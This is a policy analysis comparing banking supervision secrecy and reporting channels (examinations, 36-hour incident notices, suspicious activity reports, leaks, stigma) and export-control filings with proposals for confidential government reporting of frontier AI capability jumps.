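A bank lends money for years but lets depositors withdraw theirs on demand, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Depositors who hear of trouble do best to withdraw first, and if enough of them try, even a bank that could have recovered will fail. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank the next morning.

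In a proposed rule, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gives two reasons for secrecy. Careless disclosure could scare off customers and investors and might start a run on a bank. Fear of disclosure would also make banks less open with examiners, and examiners less frank in their criticism.

The second reason applies to AI developers almost unchanged, but the first needs adjusting. A bank hardly ever gains from news of its own weakness, so it has strong reasons to guard its secrets. But a developer may profit from a rumour that its model is far ahead, because investors and customers prefer the leading company. If the rumour sets off a race, much of the harm falls on other people, so developers may need rules that stop them from leaking.

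US banks pass bad news to the government through three main channels.

| | Examination | 36-hour notice | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The supervisor's own schedule | A computer incident that has caused harm and seriously threatens the bank's business | A transaction the bank has reason to suspect |
| Reporting clock | None; examiners ask for what they want | 36 hours from the bank's determination | 30 days from detection, or up to 60 if there is no suspect |
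| Recipient | The bank's supervisor | The bank's main federal supervisor | The Treasury's financial crimes bureau |
| Yearly volume | Not applicable | About 150 expected | About 4.6 million, from all types of financial institution |

### Examinations and who owns the results

Examiners read a bank's loan files and accounts, question its managers, and criticise weaknesses before they cause losses. They give the bank a rating from 1 (best) to 5, called CAMELS after what it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examination is the closest of the three channels to capability reporting because it produces findings whether or not there has been an incident.

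Most of what this process produces is confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve defines the term in *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The definition covers examination reports, supervisory letters and any part of any document that would reveal them. It does not cover documents that a bank prepared for its own business and still holds, although the Fed's copies are protected. A bank can therefore still publish its own figures. An AI law could likewise let a developer publish its test results while keeping the government's copy, and officials' opinion of the results, secret.

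The unusual feature is ownership. Confidential supervisory information "remains the property of the Board" of the Federal Reserve even when it sits in the bank's own filing cabinet. The bank needs written permission from the Fed's General Counsel to disclose it, except in certain cases:

- The bank may share it with its own directors and staff, and those of its affiliates, when business requires.
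- Its lawyers and auditors may see it for their work. Other contractors may see it if they need it and agree in writing to protect it, and the bank must keep a record of what it gave them.
- The Fed may pass it to other bank supervisors for supervisory purposes, with or without a request.
- Other agencies, including law enforcement, must apply in writing. They have to explain why they cannot get the information elsewhere and what they will use it for, and promise not to pass it on without permission.
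- Anyone who wants it for a lawsuit must show a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality.

A bank that receives a subpoena for such material must alert the Fed's General Counsel and tell the court about these rules. Sharing under the rules does not waive the Fed's legal privileges. A separate statute, section 1828(x) of the federal banking code, lets a bank show its supervisor a confidential memo from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. An AI developer would want the same assurance, since its lawyers will probably have advised on any alarming result.

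Banks may not disclose their CAMELS ratings except in very limited circumstances, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*. The ban sensibly covers good ratings too. If strong banks could advertise theirs, people would infer that the banks that stayed silent were weak. Government tests of AI models raise the same problem. If developers may announce that officials found nothing worrying in one model, outsiders will suspect a problem when the developers say nothing about the next.

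Bank supervisors can withhold all this from the public under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, for material related to the examination of financial institutions. The exemption does not cover AI developers. Their reports would need their own exemption, which Moran's bill would provide, or would have to qualify for a general one, such as the exemption for trade secrets.

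The criminal penalties for disclosure are uncertain. The OCC's current rule suggests that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime under a federal law against stealing government property. In August 2026 the OCC proposed deleting that reference, partly because recent court decisions cast doubt on when such prosecutions would succeed. It would still refer extraordinary cases to the Justice Department. Supervisors can also use their general enforcement powers to fine banks and their staff, which deters bank employees more than journalists.

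The same proposal would also loosen the secrecy rules, which the OCC thinks overemphasize confidentiality and hinder ordinary business, such as negotiating a merger. Banks could share confidential supervisory information without prior approval in six situations, each with its own safeguards. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, made a similar proposal in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026) calls it the agency's first major update to these rules in roughly three decades. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) lists affiliates, service providers and merger partners among those who would gain access.

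Developers would soon run into the same problem. To fix a weakness that a government tester found, a company might need to tell its cloud provider, a security contractor and perhaps a rival that uses the same software. A secrecy rule without exceptions for such disclosures would slow the repairs that the report was supposed to make possible.

### The 36-hour notice

The second channel is for emergencies. OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), a joint rule with the Fed and the FDIC, has bound banks since May 2022. A bank must notify its main federal supervisor of any "computer-security incident" that has materially disrupted the bank, or is reasonably likely to, by stopping it from serving a material portion of its customers, causing a material loss from a major line of business, or threatening US financial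 stability. It must do so as soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that the incident qualifies. An occurrence counts as an incident only if it has actually harmed an information system or the information in it.

The notice can be a phone call or an email. There is no form, and the bank need only tell the supervisor that a qualifying incident has occurred. Several banks and trade groups had asked for 72 hours, but the agencies kept the shorter deadline because the notice requires no analysis. They also wrote that they generally do not expect to take action against a bank that files by mistake. This is a useful precedent for AI. A first warning can be fast if the law requires very little information in it and does not punish honest mistakes.

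The agencies first proposed to cover incidents that "could" materially disrupt a bank. Commenters objected that almost anything could. The agencies agreed that the wording covered more speculative cases than they intended, and changed it to "reasonably likely to". Moran's bill similarly covers cyber and weapons capabilities that "could materially" help an attacker, so the Commerce Department would probably hear the same objection.

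The agencies expected only about 150 notices a year, because in their experience incidents this serious are rare. They made that estimate before the rule took effect, using supervisory records and some suspicious activity reports.

The deadline is less strict than it looks, because the clock starts only when the bank determines that a qualifying incident has occurred, and the agencies allow a "reasonable amount of time" to decide. The proposed rule would have started the clock when the bank believed in good faith that one had occurred. New York's AI law is stricter, since its 72 hours can start once there are facts supporting a reasonable belief. Banking supervisors can be more lenient because they are in regular contact with the banks and can later check what a bank knew and when.

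The rule covers only incidents that cause actual harm. If a bank's own testers discovered that a hacker could empty customers' accounts, but no one had done so, the rule would not require a notice. Examiners could still find the weakness, or ask about it, at the next examination. An incident rule can be narrow when another channel catches such findings. The US states have adopted a narrow incident rule for AI developers without similar examinations, and the quarterly summaries are a weak substitute.

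### Suspicious activity reports

Banks send their third kind of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction is out of character for the customer and has no reasonable explanation after the bank has looked into it. The last test resembles the forecast trigger for capability jumps, because the bank reports an unexplained difference between what happened and what it expected.

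A bank must file a report within 30 days of first detecting facts that may justify one, or within 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. If the matter is urgent, such as ongoing money laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. A 30-day deadline suits investigators building a case, but would be too slow for reporting a dangerous AI capability.

The existence of a suspicious activity report (SAR) is secret, as are its contents. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse, cite the rule and tell FinCEN about the request. Officials may disclose a SAR only as their duties under the Bank Secrecy Act require, and those duties don't include helping with private lawsuits. The bank can still disclose the underlying facts and documents, provided nobody involved in the transaction learns that it has filed a report.

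The ban on tipping off the subject of a report has limited use in AI, because a developer reporting a capability jump is usually reporting on itself. The ban would fit cases in which the developer learns of a new skill by watching a customer misuse the model. The broader rule that nobody may confirm whether a report exists is more useful, because it would let a company publish its own test results on its usual schedule without revealing that officials had seen them first.

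The safe harbour protects a bank and its staff from liability to anyone for filing a report, or for failing to warn the person they reported. It does not excuse the bank's own misconduct. This protection is often enough for a bank, because it mostly reports other people's wrongdoing. A developer that reports on its own model would be handing over possible evidence against itself, so it would also need a restriction on how the report could be used.

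Together these rules produced about 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, or some 12,600 a day, according to FinCEN's review of that year. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks that had filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017, and found that a median of 4 per cent led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank, but it suggests that most SARs go unread for long periods or are never read.

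Banks file so many reports because regulators can punish them for failing to file but rarely for filing too much, the safe harbour removes most of the legal risk of over-reporting, and the $5,000 threshold is low. Moran's bill has some of the same features, with a loose test, legal protection for reports and penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to report. A handful of developers would not send millions of reports, but even a few hundred would be hard for a small office of technical experts to handle.

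FinCEN has begun to ease the pressure. In October 2025, it and the banking agencies told banks that they need not document each decision not to file. This saves work but removes the written reasons an inspector would later want to see, and those reasons matter more when there are only a few decisions to review. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting institutions concentrate their anti-money-laundering efforts on higher-risk areas. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN acknowledged that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and would generally reserve serious action against an established programme for significant or systemic failures. K2 Integrity notes that the proposal would not change the requirements for suspicious activity reports (SARs).

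### How the secrets got out

On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The authorities had already moved their own announcement of the loan forward to the next morning, but by then customers were queueing outside branches. They withdrew about £1 billion that day. The queues ended only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits. By the end of the year the bank had lost more than half its retail deposits.

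The leak came less than a day before the official announcement, so it can't explain the whole run. Northern Rock had already lost much of its funding from financial markets, and news of the loan would have frightened depositors whenever it came. But because of the leak, depositors heard about the problem four days before they heard about the guarantee. The Bank of England's governor, Mervyn King, later told Parliament that he would have preferred to lend secretly but that disclosure law had prevented it. (Securities law could likewise force a listed AI developer to publish.) In October 2008 the Bank did lend secretly to two much larger banks, RBS and HBOS. The loans peaked at £61.6 billion, and the public learned of them only in November 2009, after both banks had repaid them. So officials can keep a very large secret through a crisis if few people need to know it and it only has to last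 for months.

In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, a series of stories based on more than 2,100 SARs leaked from inside the government. The SARs covered over $2 trillion of transactions between 1999 and 2017. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior FinCEN official, had pleaded guilty that January to conspiring to disclose SARs to a reporter, and later received a six-month prison sentence. The consortium calculated that the leaked reports made up less than 0.02 per cent of those filed between 2011 and 2017. A capability-reporting office, by contrast, might receive only a few dozen reports a year, and one employee could copy them all.

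In April 2025, the OCC told Congress that hackers had broken into its email and read highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks (OCC, 2025). WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the breach affected more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails between May 2024 and February 2025. The OCC cut off the hackers' access a day after it noticed unusual activity, but they had been inside for about nine months. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". No bank run followed, but a foreign intelligence service could use such information without anyone outside noticing.

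Hacking by spies is the most worrying case for AI, because a spy who reads an unreleased model's test results has good reason to keep quiet. When a reporter obtains a secret and publishes it, the company at least learns of the leak. Even the strongest legal secrecy rules do little to deter a hacker, who has already decided to break the law.

In July 2026, the three banking agencies responded by promising to collect less. They will consider reading highly sensitive documents on the bank's premises, viewing them directly on its systems, or accepting redacted versions or summaries, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). This partly reverses a trend described in *For Examiner Eyes Only*, by the securities-industry association SIFMA, in which examiners moved from inspecting records on site to working online.

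The agencies also promised to warn banks within 72 hours of a breach, but sources differ on when the 72 hours begin. The Federal Reserve (2026) says they begin when the breach is discovered. According to the joint statement, as quoted by ABA Banking Journal, they begin once an agency reasonably believes there has been a compromise and has determined which banks it affects. The second version could leave some banks waiting a long time, since the OCC was still analysing the compromised emails almost two months after it discovered the 2025 breach.

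On-site reading would suit AI well. Officials could watch a test on the developer's own machines and leave with a one-page finding, without the exploit code or training method entering a government network. But an agency that keeps no evidence cannot easily compare this year's model with last year's, or prove later what a company told it.

### What outsiders can guess

People can also work out confidential information from published data, even if nobody leaks it. The Federal Reserve uses its discount window to lend to banks that are short of cash. During the 2007–08 crisis it did not name the borrowers, but it published weekly lending totals for each of its 12 districts, and bankers worried that others in the market would guess who had borrowed. Many banks avoided the window even when it was the cheapest source of money.

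Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015) measured this reluctance in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*. In December 2007 the Fed had opened a second source of loans, the Term Auction Facility, where banks bid for funds against the same kinds of collateral. Auction money took days to arrive, so the discount window was, if anything, more convenient. A bank that cared only about cost should never have bid more than the window's posted rate. Banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid the window, and 1.26 points after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

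Banks had some reason to fear being named as borrowers. *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) studied banks that had borrowed secretly from a US government lender in the Great Depression. In August 1932 newspapers began to print partial lists of the borrowers. The banks on the lists lost about 5 to 7 per cent more deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret. Because the lists were partial and unexpected, the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of being named, though the named banks could have differed in other ways.

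Outsiders could watch AI officials for clues in the same way. Competitors would learn that something had happened, and perhaps where, from a sudden trip by CAISI staff to one company, a postponed launch or an emergency call to bank chiefs. When Bessent and Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks in April 2026, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview. If the model had still been secret, the meeting could have revealed it.

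The auctions carried less stigma, probably because many banks took part at once and nobody could tell which were desperate. The Treasury used the same idea in October 2008, when it pressed nine large banks to accept government capital together, whether or not each needed it. Routine contact with government could reduce stigma for AI developers in the same way. If every frontier developer filed a short encrypted report each week, even when it had nothing to report, outsiders would learn nothing from the fact that one had filed. Urgent notices could go through the same system and look the same from outside.

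### Knowing without acting

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of its problems long before its depositors did. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve review that Vice Chair Michael Barr led and published in April 2023. Some concerned its management of cash and interest-rate risk, the problems that brought it down. Supervisors began preparing an informal enforcement agreement in August 2022 but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

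Barr's review concluded that supervisors underestimated the problems as the bank grew and then failed to make it fix them quickly. It partly attributed less assertive supervision to earlier policy changes. Barr took office only in July 2022, so he had a reason to favor that explanation, but the number of open findings is hard to dispute. The Fed had the access, evidence and legal powers it needed but acted too slowly.

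Confidentiality may have contributed, because investors and large depositors could not see the findings and so could not press the bank to act on them. Publishing the findings in 2022 might have forced the bank to fix the problems, or it might have started the run a year earlier. Nobody can know which, and supervisors face the same uncertainty whenever they find a serious problem.

Two of the three agencies have since set a more stringent standard for issuing formal findings, known as matters requiring attention (Cooley, *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*). Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a joint rule with the FDIC in force since 2 November, examiners must put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Fed, which supervised SVB, did not join the rule but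 has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

A shorter list may help supervisors notice what matters, since 31 findings can hide the two or three that could make a bank fail. But copying the rule for AI would be a mistake. Process failings, such as an untested model or an unread evaluation, are often the earliest evidence of danger at an AI company, because no balance sheet shows the risk as a number.

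SVB's failure also suggests setting deadlines for the office that receives a report. The AI proposals set deadlines mainly for companies and their auditors. A law could give the receiving office, say, two days to assign a named official to a report and two weeks to record what it had decided to do, including a decision to do nothing. Such a record would expose delays like CISA's long wait for access to Mythos Preview while there was still time to correct them.

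### What AI supervision lacks

The largest US banks have federal examiners working on their premises all year. The examiners can ask for any record and talk to the staff who wrote it, so they don't depend on the bank to recognise what is important. A bank can't turn its examiners away, whereas METR's study inside Anthropic, the closest equivalent in AI, needed the company's consent. Resident examiners at AI developers would probably do more to reveal capability jumps than any reporting duty, but the government would have to compete for staff with the developers, who pay far more.

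Examiners and banks also share standard measures such as the capital ratio, so an official who reads that a bank's ratio has fallen below the legal minimum knows roughly how bad that is. AI has no agreed equivalent, as METR's two very different time horizons for GPT-5 show. A confidential report would therefore have to describe how the developer ran the test, which would make it longer, slower to write and more damaging if it leaked. Officials could shorten it by agreeing on standard tests with each developer in advance, so that an urgent notice could give only a score.

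Bank supervisors also have more settled authority than their AI counterparts. Congress created the OCC in 1863, and bank supervisors have since gained powers to demand records, restrict a bank's business and remove its managers. CAISI works mainly through voluntary agreements, and the Super Intelligence Force has no statutory powers. An AI company that confides in either cannot be sure how the government will respond, as Anthropic learned when the government made it take down two models in June 2026.

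Banks also get deposit insurance and access to emergency loans in return for opening their books. Without these, many would attract fewer deposits and some would not survive a panic. AI developers receive nothing comparable for a candid report. The government could offer them classified warnings about who is trying to steal their models, or help securing the weights, before a capability jump occurs. A developer that already relied on such help would have a practical reason to keep officials informed, even when the news was awkward.

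## How export-control agencies receive private notifications

Export-control agencies protect company secrets from foreign governments and companies that want the technology. This is closer to the problem posed by an unreleased AI model than bank secrecy is, since bank secrecy mainly keeps bad news from depositors.

An export control requires a company to get permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy help it review applications. BIS also drafted the abandoned 2024 rule on quarterly reports from AI developers.

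### What exporters file

BIS publishes a list that describes controlled items by their technical properties, such as a chip's processing performance. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the item falls on the list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

| Filing | Trigger | Clock | Contents | What the filer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | A planned export that needs a licence | Before the export; officials have 90 days, not counting pauses, to decide or refer it to the President | The item, its value, the buyer and the intended use | Permission to export |
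| Classification request | Doubt about where an item falls on the list | None for the exporter; BIS is supposed to answer in 14 days | Technical specifications | An official answer |
| Encryption classification request | A planned export of a more sensitive encryption product | A 30-day wait before many exports | The algorithms, the key lengths and how the product uses them | Exports to many customers without separate licences |
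| Voluntary self-disclosure | Discovery of a possible violation | First notice as soon as possible, full account within 180 days | What happened, why and who was involved | A lower penalty |

An exporter cannot ship until officials approve its licence application, so officials can expect prompt answers to follow-up questions. A developer that had only reported a test result and could keep using the model would have less reason to answer quickly.

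Classification requests could be more useful to AI developers. A developer that was unsure what counts as a dangerous capability could use a similar procedure to describe a result and ask whether it was reportable. The question would have to count as a provisional report, because an answer that took 14 days would come a week after the deadline in Moran's bill.

### Encryption notices

Encryption exporters have been sending technical secrets to an intelligence agency for decades. The US government treated most strong encryption as a munition until 1996, and in 2000 it let companies export most products after a technical review. Under the current exemption, an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), reviews all classification requests and reports for BIS. This combines BIS's knowledge of trade rules with the NSA's understanding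 of encryption. A capability report could similarly go to CAISI and the NSA at the same time, so that neither had to wait for the other to forward it.

More sensitive products require more paperwork. BIS's *License Exception ENC* requires a classification request and twice-yearly sales reports for products such as network infrastructure, unpublished encryption source code and items customised for governments. A BIS chart, *License Exception ENC (740.17)* (2012), put tools for penetration testing (breaking into a network with its owner's consent) in the same group. Many other products need no advance filing.

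If a company changes only the key length of an encryption product that has already been reviewed, it can report the upgrade briefly. BIS asks for the original classification number, the new key length and a certification that no other encryption feature has changed. BIS and the coordinator must receive this before the upgraded product is exported. After its first full report, a frontier AI developer could similarly send that report's number, the model's new score and a statement that the test set-up was the same. The format would work less well for AI because a longer key makes a given cipher predictably harder to break, whereas a higher test score has no such fixed meaning.

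BIS has dropped many encryption filing requirements as the technology became ordinary. Anyone who published encryption source code online used to have to email its web address to both agencies. Since 2021, BIS has required this only for code that uses non-standard cryptography. It made the change for administrative reasons, but the result resembles a forecast trigger because officials are now notified only of unusual designs. An AI rule could drop outdated thresholds in the same way.

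BIS also lets exporters ask for reporting arrangements that better suit their business. This flexibility is harmless for routine sales figures but would defeat the purpose of an urgent capability notice.

The NSA has a conflict of interest here. It helps defend American computers but also breaks into foreign ones, and a description of a product's encryption can help with both. The conflict would be sharper if a developer reported a model's skill at finding software flaws, because the agency might prefer to exploit some of the flaws before anyone fixed them.

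### Voluntary self-disclosure

A company that discovers it may have broken U.S. export rules can report this to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It sends a short first notice and has 180 days to supply the full account. If it meets that deadline, BIS treats the disclosure as made on the date of the first notice. The company can therefore get credit for reporting quickly without having to finish its investigation first. No such arrangement covered OpenAI's slow report to the Australian government.

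Disclosing a violation voluntarily can greatly reduce the penalty. For violations that BIS does not consider egregious, its guidelines set the starting point for the penalty at up to half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed the violation, and up to the full value if BIS found it by itself. In September 2024 BIS added that a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation counts against a company. A company earns the credit for disclosure only if it comes forward before the government has learned much the same thing from another source and started looking into it, so a company whose employees might report the violation has a reason to disclose quickly.

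Self-disclosure of export violations works because the government can offer a lighter penalty for the offence. Disclosure doesn't guarantee leniency, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still refer a serious case to the Justice Department for prosecution. Having a surprisingly capable AI model is legal, so there is no penalty to reduce. A law could offer lighter penalties for late capability reports, but only if it first made prompt reporting compulsory.

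### The confidentiality clause

One clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, protects all these filings. It bars the public release of information that the government gets through licence applications, classification requests, investigations, or "a recordkeeping or reporting requirement" under the Act. The Freedom of Information Act does not override this bar, but the Secretary of Commerce may release information after determining that doing so is in the national interest.

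If Congress added a duty to report AI capabilities to the 2018 Act, this clause would keep the reports secret from the first day, without a new exemption from public-records law.

The secrecy has large exceptions inside government:

- A congressional committee with jurisdiction can obtain the information if its chair or its senior minority-party member asks. The committee may not disclose confidential submissions unless the full committee decides that withholding them is against the national interest.
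- The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, can also see them. Its staff may disclose confidential submissions only to Congress.
- Officials who hold information relevant to enforcing the export laws must pass it to the other agencies that enforce them, as far as this is consistent with protecting intelligence and law-enforcement sources.
- Agencies with no role in enforcement may receive licensing or enforcement information case by case.

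These exceptions predate the current export law. Under the previous law, the Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the confidentiality clause was meant to keep information from the public, not from other federal agencies. Commerce could therefore share some of this information with law enforcement and intelligence agencies without first deciding that doing so served the national interest.

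The clause does not stop the government from using a filing against the company that made it. The Act also removes the right to refuse information on grounds of self-incrimination, although an individual who claims that right gets immunity in return. A ban on using the report as evidence, the main protection against self-incrimination that companies would want, would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as Moran's bill.

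Another difference from the bank rules is that the export clause restricts officials but leaves exporters free to announce their own licences. Bank supervisors own their findings and can forbid a bank to reveal them. If AI developers had the same freedom as exporters, one could advertise that its model was so strong that it had to warn the government.

Courts have upheld the secrecy. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a group that tracks the spread of weapons, requested export licence applications under the Freedom of Information Act. The Commerce Department gave it totals but withheld much of the detail. The confidentiality clause was part of a temporary law that had repeatedly expired, and presidents had used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit still upheld the department's refusal, citing the "unique statutory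 framework" Congress had created to keep export data confidential. An earlier appeals ruling, reproduced by Justia, found that Congress had changed the rules on public access in 1979 but still intended the clause to qualify for a Freedom of Information Act exemption. The 2018 Act has no expiry date and cites that exemption directly, so its clause should be at least as secure.

The department's compromise of releasing totals would not suit AI. A yearly total reveals little about any one exporter because there are thousands of them, but there are perhaps half a dozen frontier AI developers. If the number of urgent reports rose from zero to one, the developers that hadn't filed it would know that a competitor had found something.

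### Letters to a single company

BIS can also send private instructions to exporters. Several of its rules require a licence when an exporter "is informed" by BIS that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk, even if the item is not otherwise controlled for that destination. BIS can inform a single company without announcing a general rule, and may do so orally if it sends written notice within two working days. This speed makes the notices powerful and is one reason a developer might take Emil Michael's threat of export controls seriously.

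A company that receives a letter can ask for a licence or raise a constitutional objection, but it can't easily challenge the letter as unreasonable. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the federal laws that require agencies to invite public comment and that give courts their usual power to review agency decisions.

The letters soon become public when a lot of money is at stake. On 26 August 2022 the government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia told investors on 31 August, and BIS published a general rule in October. On 9 April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip, and the company announced it six days later, along with a charge of up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia had to disclose the requirements because investors needed to know about the lost sales. A frontier developer that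 received a letter about a model it had not yet sold might have less to disclose, but one that had to cancel a large foreign contract would have to tell investors, as Nvidia did.

A letter is useful only after officials know what to restrict. If a developer reported a model that could hack into power stations, BIS might use a letter to stop the developer from sending the weights abroad, without publicly explaining why. The restriction would apply only to that developer. To restrict competitors close to the same capability, BIS would have to write to them too, and if the letter described the capability, they could infer that somebody had probably achieved it.

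### When showing is exporting

Under the "deemed exports" rule, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's country. Showing them a design, explaining a method aloud or letting them read the code can each count as an export. US citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum are not considered foreign persons. For everyone else, BIS goes by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it would treat a researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

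The rule matters a great deal to AI because many of the field's researchers come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, estimated that in 2022 people with first degrees from China made up 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions, slightly more than those with first degrees from the US. Many of them will have green cards or citizenship by now, so fewer would need licences, and nobody outside the companies knows how many.

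Suppose BIS had controlled the technology behind models as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had applied for licences for its foreign staff on 24 February 2026, the day it opened the model to wide internal use. A decision that took the full 90 days would have come on 25 May, almost seven weeks after the public announcement. Until then, some of the staff who built the model might have been barred from discussing how it worked, including any who were investigating whether it was dangerous.

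A developer would probably respond to the control by splitting its teams by nationality, which would leave fewer people able to leak a discovery but also fewer able to check it. Some researchers would move to foreign labs and take their general skills with them. The developer would also have a reason not to test for any capability that would trigger the control.

Careful drafting could avoid much of this harm. The rule covers technology and source code, and using a finished program does not normally reveal either. A control limited to the weights and the training method would let foreign staff query the model through an internal interface, unless its outputs revealed controlled technology. BIS could also approve a company's whole security plan once instead of considering each employee separately.

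The rule does have one advantage for the government, since it can apply to a model that the developer keeps in-house. If a developer applied to show a new training method to a German colleague, BIS would learn of the method before any release. But the warning would depend on who works there, because a developer whose research team consisted entirely of Americans and green-card holders could make the same discovery without filing anything.

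### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS tried to control AI models directly in January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mostly restricted chips, but it also added the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the control list. A company would have needed permission to send such weights abroad, with a presumption of denial for most applications to send them outside a group of trusted partners. An exception covered many transfers to companies based in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories.

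The entry applied only to closed models, whose weights the developer had not published. BIS also excluded closed models weaker than the best model with published weights. This was a sensible way to keep the control up to date, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, two days before most companies had to comply. It said the framework would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. These objections concerned the whole rule, especially its limits on chips, so the control on weights was dropped with little scrutiny of its own merits.

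Even if the rule had survived, it would have been a poor source of information about capability jumps. Like the EU's notice, it depended on training compute, and an application would normally have described the recipient and the weights, not the latest test results. A developer could also have served foreign customers from data centres in the United States, sending them the model's answers without exporting the weights.

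### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a broader proposal, a draft that would add 40 technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to the state-media report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), prohibited exports would include the core technology of large models trained on especially sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Exports of designs for certain stacked AI chips would be restricted but not prohibited.

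So the most severe controls depend largely on a model's training data and whom it serves. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says one of the ministry's aims in the draft was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malware by themselves.

The ministry has required exporters to register certain overseas transfers since the day it published the draft rules, a month before the public consultation closed. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered within six days to release models openly and license them for use abroad. The requirement started much faster than the 2025 American rule, which gave most companies four months to prepare and then never took effect. Registration is also less demanding than licensing, and it lets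 officials see what is leaving the country while they decide what to restrict.

A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported the two registrations. The companies may have welcomed the publicity, since it reassured foreign customers. But if official outlets announce who has registered, they reveal that a filing exists even when its contents are secret, and people will wonder about any developer they don't name.

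The two countries' approaches differ most on open release. US export rules generally do not cover published software and technology, so a developer that posts a model's weights publicly usually needs no licence. China's draft also exempts technology already in the public domain, but the registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that a new open release sometimes requires a filing first. Chinese officials could therefore learn of a strong open model shortly before the public does.

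Like the American system, the draft does not restrict remote use. It excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so a company can sell a restricted model's services worldwide while the model stays on Chinese servers. AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, which would go further than the October draft.

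### Models that never leave the company

Companies submit export filings when they plan a transfer, but a capability report has to start with a discovery. Anthropic could discover Mythos Preview's skill, give staff access to the model and serve its first customers without sending the weights abroad. If the weights stayed in American data centres, even the 2025 rule would not have required an export application before the April announcement. A developer that used a model only to speed up its own research might never file.

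A list of controlled capabilities would not close this gap by itself. BIS could add an entry for models that can break into fully patched computers, but the entry would still govern only their transfer. To learn about models kept in-house, the government would need a law requiring companies to report when they first have a listed capability, even if they don't plan to export anything. The encryption rules suggest a two-step process, in which a developer could send a short notice at the time of discovery and apply for a licence only if the weights or the method were to go abroad.

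BIS would have to write the entries differently from many of its current ones. For example, it now controls software "specially designed" or modified to generate or deliver certain hacking tools. Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general training, so an entry based on the maker's purpose might not cover it. The entry would have to describe what the model achieves in a test, which raises measurement problems.

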